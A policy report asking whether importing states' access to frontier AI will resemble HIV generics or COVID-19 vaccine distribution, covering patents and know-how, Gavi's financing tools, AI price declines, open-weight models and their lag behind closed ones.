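# Will access to frontier AI follow the pattern of pharmaceutical technology transfer?

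## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Technology transfer gives a firm or country the rights, knowledge and means to make a product, rather than just the product itself. A country that imports tablets has received a medicine, but it has received the technology only if its own firms have the formula, the legal permission and a working factory. People in global health have disputed this difference for some thirty years, most notably in two episodes.

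Combinations of antiretroviral drugs, which stop HIV from multiplying in the body, came into use in 1996. Deaths from AIDS in the United States fell by 47 per cent within a year. *Law and Global Governance of Infectious Disease*, an article on the legal history of access to medicines, reports that an estimated 12 million people with HIV in Africa died over the following decade while waiting for the drugs. Copying, licences and pooled international money then cut prices by more than 99 per cent, and about three-quarters of people with HIV worldwide now receive treatment.

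By contrast, a year after regulators registered the first COVID-19 vaccine, health workers had given nine billion doses, about 1 per cent of them in low-income countries. COVAX, the international purchasing scheme, had sought enough doses for a fifth of the population in 92 poorer countries, but according to the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, wealthy states bought directly from the manufacturers and India halted exports. The few firms that made the vaccines and a few governments decided where the doses went.

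Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, which can write, program, translate and reason across subjects. A handful of firms develop them, mainly in the United States and China. This report calls the countries where these firms are based producing states. Nearly every other country is an importing state, which depends on models developed elsewhere. Importing states may get frontier AI as they got HIV drugs, late but eventually at low prices and from many suppliers. They may instead get it as they got COVID-19 vaccines, after those who control the supply have met their own needs. A third possibility is early access without control of the technology. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries by early 2025, as Dennis, Manning and colleagues noted in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025). No HIV drug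 became available nearly as fast. But the users' governments hold none of the technology behind these services, and the owners can shut them down.

### What changes hands with a pill and with a vaccine

Most HIV drugs are small molecules, compounds that a chemist can describe completely with a formula. The originator, the firm that first developed the drug, usually protects it with a patent, which is a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. A state grants a patent for a limited time, and in return the inventor must publish how the invention works. A competent chemist at a rival firm can therefore identify the compound from the patent and usually find a way to make it. A copy made by a firm other than the originator is called a generic. Making one requires the formula, permission and a factory, and the formula is the easiest of these to get.

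More than fifty countries once granted no patents on medicines, so firms there could lawfully copy a foreign drug without the owner's permission. That changed with TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, in force since 1995. TRIPS obliges member states to grant patents in every field of technology, including medicines, for at least twenty years, though the least developed countries are still exempt. A firm that wants to make a generic before the patent expires needs a licence. A voluntary licence is permission that the owner gives on agreed terms. A compulsory licence is permission that a government gives without the owner's consent, in return for payment to the owner. In the Doha Declaration of 2001, the WTO's members affirmed that states may interpret TRIPS in a way that protects public health. Later rules made it easier for countries without drug factories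 to import generics under compulsory licences, as *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) explains.

Vaccines need more than this. The Medicines Patent Pool, which negotiates licences on behalf of poorer countries, began with small molecules and has since moved on to what CERDI (2026), a French research centre, calls more complex technologies. These include biotherapeutics, which are large molecules derived from living organisms, and mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions into the body's cells. Whether these products work depends largely on how a plant mixes, purifies and tests the material, and a formula doesn't include that information. It is part of know-how, the unpublished practical knowledge that makes a process succeed, which firms often hold as a trade secret.

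A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes care to keep from others. Unlike a patent, it has no expiry date, and its owner does not publish it. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the example of obstetric forceps, which the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed in the early 1600s. No law forced the family to share the instrument, and they hid it from rivals for more than three generations, under surgical drapes if need be. Other doctors got forceps only after a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, independently invented a similar instrument and showed it publicly in 1723.

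A state can override a patent by legal order, which gives a vaccine maker the right to produce the vaccine. To produce it safely, the maker also needs people who already know the process and specialised inputs such as the fatty particles that enclose the mRNA. Medicines Law & Policy, a group of experts on drug patents, found no provision on access to know-how or trade secrets in drafts of the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement, and wrote one of its own. Transfer is slow even when those who know the process are willing to teach it. The Medicines Patent Pool's review of 2025, *From innovation to access*, reports that three of the thirteen manufacturers in its technology transfer programme had completed an mRNA transfer and made their first batches.

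### What changes hands with an AI model

Developers train a model by feeding it enormous quantities of text, images and other data. Whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. These numbers are called weights, and once training ends they are the model. The first and most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, meaning the specialised chips and the data centres that house them.

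What an importing state gets depends on how far down this chain its access reaches. The shallowest form is access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one computer send requests to another. The customer sends text over the internet to the owner's machines, which run the model and send back an answer. Consumer applications such as ChatGPT work the same way behind a chat window. The customer receives answers, much as a patient receives tablets, but never obtains the model.

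Under hosted deployment, the originator's model runs in a data centre inside the importing state but stays under the originator's control. Users' data can remain in the country, and a cut cable abroad disrupts service less, but the importing state still has no access to the weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led alliance that would train a shared frontier model. The alliance would either offer users in partner states access through a central API or transfer the model to a licensed body in each partner state, which would sell API access there. The second option goes further than hosted deployment and is the closest AI equivalent to a generic maker with a voluntary licence.

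An open-weight model is one whose owner has published the weights for anyone to download. The holder can run it without asking permission and adapt it by training it a little further on local data. This position resembles that of a generic drug firm, and is better in one respect, since copying a file is far easier than synthesising a drug. But the file is useless without compute. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes in the foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) that an openly licensed system may "still remain out of reach for most", because the data, the machines and the expertise to operate it are elsewhere. Having the weights also does not teach the holder how to build a better model. A generic firm that has mastered one drug has learned some chemistry it can use on the next, whereas a ministry that downloads a model gains little beyond the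 finished product unless its engineers do more with it.

The deepest form of access is the ability to train a frontier model, which takes compute on the scale just described, data, skilled people and knowledge of methods that firms guard closely. Dennis and colleagues write that developers rarely release everything another team would need to repeat a training run, and that many regard this information as the core of their business. Some of it may not be written down. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of how funding shapes the use of AI in science, suggests that part of industry researchers' advantage is engineering know-how that they take with them when they move. In its dependence on know-how, a frontier model is much closer to an mRNA vaccine than to an HIV pill.

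One large difference from both is how the product is protected. A drug firm sells its product and relies on law to stop others from copying it. The owner of a closed model, which customers can reach only through an API or application, need not release the model itself. Secrecy and physical control of the weights provide most of the protection, and patents matter much less. An importing state may therefore gain very little even if it wins every argument about patents.

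### Who has made the comparison, and why

The comparison comes up most often in proposals for new institutions. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), a group of academics and researchers at AI companies, suggested a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to spread access to the technology. They cited two public-private partnerships as precedents: Gavi, which pools money and demand to buy vaccines for poorer countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. They also warned that the collaborative might disappoint, because models with dangerous uses are hard to distribute widely and many societies lack the infrastructure and training to benefit. ITS Rio, a Brazilian civil society organisation, wants a Gavi for computing power, which it proposes in *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*. Its director pitched the idea as "GAVI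 for AI" in the Internet Governance Forum's *Bridging the Compute Divide* (2025) session.

These papers mainly borrow medicine's way of organising money. The analogy is weaker on what the money buys. Once Gavi has delivered a vaccine, the recipient has the dose and the supplier can't take it back. A fund that bought API access would be paying for time on someone else's machines, and the provider could cut off that access.

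Writers on AI benefit-sharing, the effort to widen international access to AI's economic and social gains, also use global health's record as evidence of how promises to share turn out. Wiaterek and Snoeij argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that benefit-sharing in global health has mostly fallen short of equity, and that AI is on a similar path. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, but they mention medicines only in passing and leave open how to honour the claim.

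Health organisations have meanwhile begun to work on AI directly. The World Economic Forum's *How we can harness AI for a healthier, more equitable world* (2025) reports that countries financed by the Global Fund have used AI since 2018, mainly against tuberculosis. Barrie's *Gates Foundation and OpenAI forge $50m AI health partnership in Africa* (2026) describes a scheme to reach 1,000 primary care clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. Such work aims to get useful tools into clinics and seldom draws on the history of drug access. The Clinton Health Access Initiative made its name by negotiating lower prices for HIV drugs. Yet *AI Commons for Global Health* (2026), which launches its shared pool of data and designs, warns that global health has seen this before and cites internet health tools and mobile phone apps as the precedents.

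*How AI can help bridge healthcare gaps worldwide* (Iyer, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. Iyer runs the Access to Medicine Foundation, which ranks drug companies by what they do for patients in poorer countries. Iyer wants similar pressure on technology firms, but notes that AI is not a drug, device or service in the traditional sense, so companies that work across borders face a patchwork of rules.

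Most of the literature treats the two fields separately. Specialists in access to medicines write about patents, prices and factories, and specialists in AI governance write about chips, model releases and export controls. Work that mentions both usually compares them only in a sentence or a list of precedents. Any parallel is therefore an inference from separate bodies of evidence, and it is only as strong as the similarity between what is transferred in each field.

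### Four questions for every route

An importing state might get a medicine or a model by buying it, copying it, licensing it, compelling access to it, producing it locally or bargaining for it. Asking the same four questions about each route helps to compare them.

A transfer may provide the product, permission to make it, or the know-how or physical means to make it, and similar-looking gifts can differ a lot. *Open Science, Closed Models* gives an example from research funding. A donated chip runs any model the scientist chooses, whereas cloud credits can be spent only on the issuing company's platform.

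*Who can withdraw it?* A supplier cannot take back tablets it has already delivered, but it can stop the next shipment. Skills that a factory's staff have learned stay with them. A model's owner, or the owner's government, can end API access at any time. Nobody can recall published weights once people have downloaded them. This is their main attraction for an importing state, but it also gives safety specialists good reason to worry, because a dangerous model would be just as hard to recall.

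*How long is the delay?* Delay here means the time between a product's first use in producing states and comparable use in importing states. An approved drug that hardly any patient can afford is not in comparable use, and neither is a chatbot open to a whole country where most people are offline. Dennis and colleagues put the share of the world's population without reliable internet access at about a third. Delays of the same length also have different effects in the two fields. A ten-year-old HIV drug still suppresses the virus, but a model that led the field two years ago is no longer frontier AI, so a state that always receives models two years late never has frontier AI.

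Once a factory runs at scale, making and delivering pills for one more patient costs little. Knowledge costs nothing to share again, and copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. But running the model takes chips and electricity for every answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from using more compute at the time of use. Someone has to pay for this as long as people use the model. In this respect AI resembles HIV treatment, which patients take for life, more than a childhood vaccine, which a donor can pay for once.

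## Buying access: subsidised medicines and paid AI services

An importing state can pay for what it needs, but this used to work badly for newer vaccines. In 2000 fewer than one in ten infants in the World Health Organization's African region received vaccines against hepatitis B and Hib, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, while more than half received the older vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. By 2017 more than 70 per cent were getting the newer ones too. Donors' money explains much of the change, as does the way the buyers organised themselves.

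### How poor countries came to afford new vaccines

Under tiered pricing, a firm with a patented vaccine charges rich buyers more than poor ones. This can be profitable because any price above the cost of making another dose earns the firm something, as long as the cheap doses don't end up in rich markets. But the firm sets the tiers. In 2011 the MSF Access Campaign, which works on drug prices for Médecins Sans Frontières, compared what two firms charged Gavi to protect a child against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. GSK had just cut its price for a full course from $15 to $5. Merck still charged $15, and offered $10.50 once Gavi had bought 30 million doses.

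One small country can do little about a gap like that, so Gavi pools the orders of lower-income countries, currently 57 of them, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, buys most of the vaccines by tender. A manufacturer that wins a large order knows roughly what it will sell for years ahead, which can justify building a plant. New producers from emerging economies began supplying the five-in-one vaccine, which covers diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough, hepatitis B and Hib. Its average price fell below $3 a dose in 2010, almost 50 cents less than the year before. IFFIm's *GAVI's impact on vaccine market is bringing down prices* put the saving at about $55 million, enough to immunise another 6.3 million children. Rich countries did not use this version of the vaccine, so Gavi did not have to outbid them for it.

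The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) raises money for Gavi by selling bonds backed by donor governments' signed promises to pay over many years. The donors' payments later repay the investors, so Gavi can spend now what it would otherwise have received over a decade or more. In November 2025, Gavi used this money to pay the Serum Institute of India in advance for the R21 malaria vaccine. In return, the price will drop from $3.90 to $2.99 a dose around the end of 2026 (Ravelo, 2025, *UNICEF, Gavi deal slashes malaria vaccine price to $2.99 per dose*). UNICEF USA expects savings of up to $90 million, enough to fully vaccinate nearly 7 million more children over five years.

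Pooled orders and bonds help to buy vaccines that factories can already make in quantity. An advance market commitment addresses an earlier problem, since no firm will build capacity for customers who may have no money when the doses are ready. Donors promise in advance to top up the price of each dose that poor countries order, and the firm agrees to keep supplying at a lower price afterwards. The $1.5 billion pilot was for pneumococcal vaccine, which protects against the leading cause of pneumonia. The country or Gavi paid at most $3.30 of the $7.00 price per dose, and the donors' fund covered the rest (UNICEF, 2024).

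Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, counted three vaccines and more than 150 million immunised children after ten years, and estimated that about 700,000 lives had been saved. Kremer had long promoted such commitments, and the count cannot show what would have happened without one. Pfizer and GSK were already developing pneumococcal vaccines for rich markets, so the money mostly bought factory capacity and a price ceiling. The Serum Institute later introduced its own version, which lower-income countries could buy by June 2020 for $2.00 a dose, 43 per cent below Gavi's starting price, according to the release in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower-income countries* (2020). Coverage in the countries Gavi supports had reached 49 per cent in 2019, just above the world average. The first vaccine of this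 kind had gone on sale in the United States in 2000, so even in this successful case, reaching that coverage took nearly two decades.

### Paying a rising share

Gavi intends its vaccine subsidies to end as countries grow richer. Under the rules in its *What is co-financing?*, the poorest countries contribute a flat 20 cents for each dose of most routine vaccines. As a country's income grows, it moves to contributing a share of the price, which rises by 15 per cent a year until it reaches 80 per cent. The increase is proportional, so a share that begins at 10 per cent takes nine years to pass 35 per cent. Once the share has passed 35 per cent and average income per head has passed a ceiling, the country has eight years to reach the full price. That ceiling was $1,730 in 2023. *Updated eligibility and transition and co-financing policies for Gavi 6.0*, from Immunization Economics, puts it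 at $2,300 from 2026.

A government that misses its payments cannot get new vaccines through the scheme. If a country has been in default for a year, Gavi's *Co-financing Policy* (2026) suspends support for the vaccine concerned until the country clears its arrears, unless the board grants an exception. According to Joi's *How Gavi's pioneering co-financing model ensures sustainable vaccine programmes* (2025), no country had reached that point. By then, nineteen countries had taken over the full cost of their routine programmes, and most of the others contributed an amount equal to less than 2 per cent of government health spending. The lower-income countries paid a record $302 million for 2025 (Gavi, 2026). A finance ministry can plan for this bill because it knows roughly how many children will be born and what a dose will cost.

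The system works well when measured by vaccine coverage. In 2025, 82 per cent of children in Gavi-supported countries received the third dose of the basic diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine, compared with 85 per cent worldwide. Gavi (2026) calls this the smallest gap on record.

It also depends on donors, and many are now giving less. Official aid fell by 23.1 per cent in real terms in 2025, the largest annual fall on record, according to Welch and Laub's *Beyond the headline* (2026). Gavi had asked for $11.9 billion for 2026 to 2030 and announced a little over $9 billion, of which only $6 billion was new and the rest was carried forward from earlier commitments. It expects to have about $1.7 billion less for buying vaccines than it had planned in July 2025, a cut of roughly a fifth. It has also reduced its staff from 643 to 440, according to Health Policy Watch's *Gavi Cuts Staff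 and Support to WHO and UNICEF*. Its board has kept the target of reaching 500 million children.

The United States held back its contribution to Gavi until July 2026, then released $600 million on two conditions, neither of which came from the countries whose children receive the vaccines. According to *Gavi Welcomes Restoration of US Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026), Gavi must work towards giving up vaccines that contain thimerosal, a preservative that regulators consider safe and that makes cheap multi-dose vials possible. The second condition is that none of the money may reach the World Health Organization.

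Aid cuts at the Global Fund, which pays for HIV drugs among other things, can interrupt treatment that is working. A shortfall in money for childhood vaccines, by contrast, leaves some children unprotected but doesn't undo the protection of those already vaccinated. Welch and Laub note that the Global Fund has responded to its shortfall by concentrating on the poorest countries and is reducing what it gives to middle-income ones. A country that relied on a donor to pay for its AI services would run the same risk of interruption.

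### What an AI customer pays for

AI firms sell access in two main forms. Consumer applications usually have a free tier, with limits on use and often a weaker model, and paid subscriptions with higher limits and stronger models. Software developers, companies and ministries buy API access, usually priced per token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Models that reason at length before answering use many tokens, which the customer pays for. AI firms also decide which countries they serve, and residents of the few they leave out cannot officially buy access. In the countries they do serve, a tutoring firm in Kampala can usually buy the same model on the same day as one in Chicago, without a donor arranging it. No vaccine programme has matched this simultaneous access.

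The price of an AI answer of a given quality is also falling far faster than the price of any medicine has. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. The study tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and found that it fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science questions at an average of 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. By comparison, the price of Gavi's pneumococcal vaccine, a celebrated success, fell by 43 per cent over ten years.

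Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, and other estimates it cites range from about 3-fold on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. Nils Lehr, a reader of their article, noted that AI firms are losing money, so investors may be subsidising part of the fall. Such a subsidy can end, which makes it harder to plan a budget. Even so, the lowest of these estimates would be a very large price fall for a drug.

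The price falls fastest just after a new level of performance appears, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that firms can charge a premium for a short time, until competition and better technology remove it. An importing state that can't afford the premium has to wait for the price to fall.

### Whether the best model stays scarce

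In his May 2026 essay *Cut Off*, Anton Leicht argues that cheaper tokens will not solve the access problem. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer, which is why firms such as Microsoft wanted every customer they could get. Each answer from a frontier model takes time on scarce chips, which developers have repeatedly run short of. Anthropic ran so short that it looked for spare capacity in other firms' data centres, including one owned by its rival xAI. A new customer in a poor country may therefore take capacity that a richer customer would have paid more for. Leicht accepts that the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic had just released to a few selected companies, might be very cheap a year later. But he argues that the model after Mythos will not be cheaper than Mythos was, and that the best models have been getting more expensive for years.

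Leicht's claim is compatible with the Epoch AI estimate, because Roodman and Bye track how the cost of a given capability changes as it ages, whereas Leicht is writing about the best capability available today. *The Price of Progress* supports both, since it also concludes that much of the recent progress on tests came from models that cost more to run.

Whether scarcity lasts depends on how fast the supply of computing grows compared with demand. Epoch AI, in *Our latest work*, estimates that capacity for running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026. According to the same page, demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. So Leicht is probably right about the shortage. It is harder to establish who will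 go without. Leicht's essay forecasts that American firms will come first and that European businesses and slow-moving governments will fall behind, but it gives little evidence for this.

Even in that forecast, everyone gets some access to a new model a few months after its development. But most customers would not get enough access, or the freedom to use the model as they like, because they would reach it only through products that restrict it to uses their makers have chosen. For an importing state, failure would therefore look like lower usage limits, approval procedures for API customers, and a free tier that falls further behind the paid one, rather than the complete lack of supply that can occur with medicines.

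How much this matters depends on the use. A midwife who wants to know whether a patient's blood pressure is dangerous needs a correct answer, which is just as useful if someone else has a better model. But a ministry defending its tax records against hackers may find last year's model inadequate if the attackers have this year's, even if the older model is cheap and reliable. The same holds for a software firm competing with foreign rivals. The record in medicines is a poor guide to uses where one party's better model harms another, because one patient's better drug does not harm other patients.

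### What it would cost a school or a clinic

Some arithmetic shows how different the two goods are. Suppose every pupil asks a model 20 questions on each of 200 school days, and every health worker asks 50 on each of 250 working days. The low price in the table is the $0.0004 per answer that Roodman and Bye found for GPT-5.6 Luna. The high price is $0.30, which an answer of the same quality cost in January 2025, and it stands in for the price of a new frontier model.

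| User | Questions a year | Yearly cost at $0.0004 a question | Yearly cost at $0.30 a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil | 4,000 | $1.60 | $1,200 |
| Health worker | 12,500 | $5 | $3,750 |

If the government also spends $50 a year on each pupil and $10 a year on health care for each inhabitant, round figures roughly typical of a low-income country, the cheap model would take about 3 per cent of the school budget and the expensive one would cost 24 times the whole budget. With one health worker for every thousand people, the cheap model would cost half a cent per inhabitant and the expensive one $3.75, which is more than a third of all public spending on health.

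For a country with five million pupils, the two options cost $8 million and $6 billion a year. Gavi's whole budget for 57 countries from 2026 to 2030 is $10.2 billion.

These estimates are rough. A pupil's question is easier than a PhD-level one and would probably cost less, while a question with a long patient record would cost more. The estimates also leave out the phone or laptop, the electricity, the internet connection and checking that the answers are right in the local language. For the cheap model, those costs would almost certainly exceed the bill for the model.

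At the average rate of decline, 13-fold a year, the price of the pupil's questions would take about two and a half years to fall from $1,200 to $1.60. On this test it took under eighteen months. A poor country can therefore buy its schools a model that is roughly two years old without help from any donor. HIV patients in Africa waited far longer for their drugs. But a country that buys in this way stays about two years behind the frontier.

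### Copying the health funds

Gavi's methods transfer less easily to AI services. A multi-year contract at a fixed price gives a vaccine maker the confidence to build a plant. But if AI prices keep falling 13-fold a year, a buyer who fixed today's price would within a year be paying thirteen times the market rate for the same capability. Bonds bring spending forward, which makes sense for vaccines because a child who misses one this year may die. A fund that used bonds to buy model use in advance would be buying when it was most expensive. Pooled orders would also be less effective. Gavi was the main customer for the five-in-one vaccine, but Anthropic spends about as much on computing in one quarter as Gavi has for five years, so a combined order from the poorest countries would be small by comparison.

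Under tiered pricing, a developer loses little by selling cheaply to a health ministry when its chips would otherwise be idle, but a great deal when full-price customers are waiting. An advance market commitment looks like the best fit, since the pneumococcal vaccine pilot dealt with a shortage of capacity. Under such an arrangement, which none of the three main proposals quite matches, donors could promise to top up what clinics and schools in poor countries pay for AI services, provided the supplier built or reserved the chips needed.

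The alliance that ITS Rio wants would buy computing power, mainly so that developers in poorer countries could train their own models. The draft, from late 2024 or after, proposes a Compute Power Fund financed by governments, technology companies and philanthropists. It also proposes compute bonds modelled on IFFIm, country contributions that rise with income, and regional hubs that would offer training and technical help as well as machines. The draft cites a cost of $70 million for a three-month training run, well below that of a frontier model, so even a generous fund would be paying for smaller or more specialised models. Backing the bonds with corporate commitments also carries a risk that Gavi's bonds avoid. A government that breaks a pledge to IFFIm owes money, but a technology company that contributes computing time still owns the machines and can favour the users it prefers.

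A UN advisory body on AI proposed a broader global fund for AI in September 2024. In ITS Rio's draft, the fund would support a shared pool of computing for training models in low-income countries, testing tools and benchmarks, common safety and governance standards, and data sets and models for development projects. It would take public and private contributions under independent management. The Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted the same month, did not create the fund. The compact asked for options for voluntary financing and called for more investment, "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy". Gavi was built on multi-year pledges from governments, and a fund that can count only on voluntary gifts would find it much harder to make five-year commitments to a school system.

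The Clinton Health Access Initiative launched the AI Commons for Global Health in July 2026 with the Agency Fund and Endless Network. One of the commons' four working groups is setting up a marketplace for health data from low- and middle-income countries, and another is drawing up a free design for software that helps clinicians make decisions. The other two are writing tests to show whether a tool works in a given setting and guidance for governments on choosing and buying one. The commons would not buy models or computing. Its buying guidance is the closest it comes to UNICEF's tenders, but each government would still negotiate alone. Its one advantage over a fund that rents machines is that a ministry can keep using a published design and a set of tests after the donors leave.

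## Copying: generic medicines and open-weight models

Pooled orders made Gavi's vaccines cheaper, but the manufacturers still decided what to make and what to charge. HIV drug prices fell by a much larger factor, mainly because firms in India copied the drugs.

### From $10,400 a year to $45

Combination therapy for HIV, which came into use in 1996, involves taking three drugs at once. The virus mutates so quickly that it soon becomes resistant to a single drug, but rarely to three at once. In the United States, a year's supply cost more than $10,000. Many African governments were then spending less than $10 per person on health each year.

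India's Patents Act of 1970 abolished patents on medicines themselves but let firms patent their processes for making them, so a rival that found another way to make the same molecule could lawfully sell it. Over the next three decades, Indian firms competed on price and built up teams of chemists who specialised in finding alternative processes. By 2000 one of them, Cipla of Bombay, could make stavudine, lamivudine and nevirapine, three HIV drugs that three different companies sold in rich countries.

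According to the news site Quartz, William Haddad, an American campaigner for generic drugs, asked Cipla's head, Yusuf Hamied, whether the firm could sell its AIDS drug combination for a dollar a day. Hamied agreed after a rough calculation, but only for Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The New York Times put the story on its front page on 7 February 2001. MSF calculated that its price of $350 a year was 96.6 per cent below the roughly $10,400 that the same drugs cost in the United States. Cipla offered them to governments for $600, about $400 less than the competing offer, according to MSF's *Offer to Africa On AIDS Drug*. Cipla at first wanted MSF to back each government's purchase, which MSF called impractical. Two weeks later they dropped the condition, and MSF's *Progress Reported on Implementation of Offer for More Affordable Anti-AIDS Drug* (2001) announced that any developing country's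 government could order directly, with no limit on time, place or quantity.

By the end of 2003 Cipla had halved its price for the combination to $140 a year, while the patented equivalents cost about $700, according to Dawn's *Cost of Aids drug slashed in India*. Cipla had also improved on the originals by putting all three drugs into one pill, which patients took twice a day. The patented versions came only as three separate pills because no single originator owned all three drugs.

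The standard treatment today is a newer combination in a single daily pill and costs less than $45 a year in poorer countries. UNAIDS's *Global HIV & AIDS statistics* (2026) reports that 32.1 million of the 41.0 million people living with HIV were on treatment in 2025. About a decade after generics began to spread, originator companies were still offering poorer countries the usual first treatment for $1,033 a year. At that price, drugs for everyone now on treatment would cost about $33 billion a year, compared with about $1.4 billion at $45.

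### Why the copies worked

A molecule of lamivudine has only 26 atoms, so a generic maker can reproduce it exactly. The maker still has to show that its tablet delivers the drug as well as the original does, but regulators accept a small study instead of new trials on patients. A few dozen healthy volunteers take both tablets at different times, and researchers measure how much of the drug reaches the blood and how fast. The regulator treats the tablets as equivalent if the results are close enough, which usually means that the likely range of their ratio is between 80 and 125 per cent.

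Many poor countries had no regulator able to check this. From 2001 the World Health Organization inspected factories and reviewed the data on their behalf, and from 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration did the same for drugs that the American AIDS programme bought for use abroad. Donors paid for orders large enough for several Indian firms to build up production and undercut one another. Without donors' money, even $140 a year would have been too much for most of the patients. International funding for HIV treatment now comes to about $8.1 billion a year.

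TRIPS also restricted copying by obliging India to grant patents on medicines themselves from 2005. Indian firms therefore make the newer HIV drugs mostly under licences from the patent owners.

Medicines made by living cells are much harder to copy. Trastuzumab, an antibody that treats some breast cancers, has more than 20,000 atoms, and the cells that make it attach sugar chains that vary a little from batch to batch. A second manufacturer starts with different cells and never gets exactly the same product. Its version is a biosimilar, a biological medicine close enough to the original for doctors to use it in the same way. To show this, the manufacturer compares the two products in many laboratory tests and has often had to compare them in a patient trial too. Development can cost $100 million or more, compared with a few million for an ordinary generic, so fewer firms try and prices fall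 less. In October 2025 the US regulator proposed dropping the comparative patient trial in most cases, because laboratory methods now detect differences that such trials would miss. Vaccine makers have had no such relief, and the Serum Institute had to test its cheaper pneumococcal vaccine on infants in The Gambia before it could sell it to Gavi.

### What the publisher of a model gives away

Open-weight models are the nearest thing in AI to generics, but their developers train their own weights and choose to publish them. Nobody has copied a closed model's weights and put them on sale.

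Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes how Chinese developers at first built on the American firm Meta's Llama models and then overtook them. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025. Alibaba publishes the Qwen models, Moonshot AI the Kimi models and Z.ai the GLM models. Baidu, which had kept its models closed, has also released the weights of some of its main ones. American firms also publish weights, including OpenAI, Google and, since 1 December 2026, Amazon with its Ergo model.

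Licences for open-weight models vary, and many are as loose as those for free software. The licence for Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, is stricter for some companies. Any company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially (Willison 2026). A large cloud company needs this agreement, but a ministry that runs K3 for its own staff doesn't. Just after the weights came out, most of the seven firms selling K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, charged the same as Moonshot: $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. Seven generic makers of an HIV drug would have competed the price down, and the licence condition may be why most of these firms didn't.

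Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included a full account of its training data.

Running the best of these models also takes expensive hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active at any one time. Using so few at once reduces the computation, but the machine must still hold all the weights in memory. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, notes that K3 stores them at low precision. At half a byte each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fills the memory of ten Nvidia H200 data-centre chips, and running the model requires more memory on top of that. A standard server holds eight such chips and costs a few hundred thousand dollars.

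Smaller models need much less hardware but score lower. On the composite index that Mozilla used, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader, the best one that fits on a single server was ten points behind, and the best one for a single graphics chip was 23 points behind. Mozilla's report mentions farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. In August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before.

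### How many months behind

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models of any kind between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Its researchers combine the results of many tests into one score for each model. For each day in that period, they found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. They counted the time since that date as the gap.

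"Not significantly better" is a generous rule. Each score has a margin of error, so the researchers recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results. If the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, they counted it as having caught up. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). The margins of error overlap so widely that the rule would probably count it as level with both. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher, the average gap grew to six months.

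Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. The comparison also leaves out models that the leading firms have not released, so the best closed models may be further ahead than outsiders can measure.

CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, showed how large the first effect can be. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI's nine tests, two of which used unpublished material, put it eight months behind. On a public set of competition mathematics, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent against 100 for GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 per cent against 78. These results call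 for some caution because CAISI belongs to a government that sees itself in a race with China. However, it chose its tests before seeing any results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

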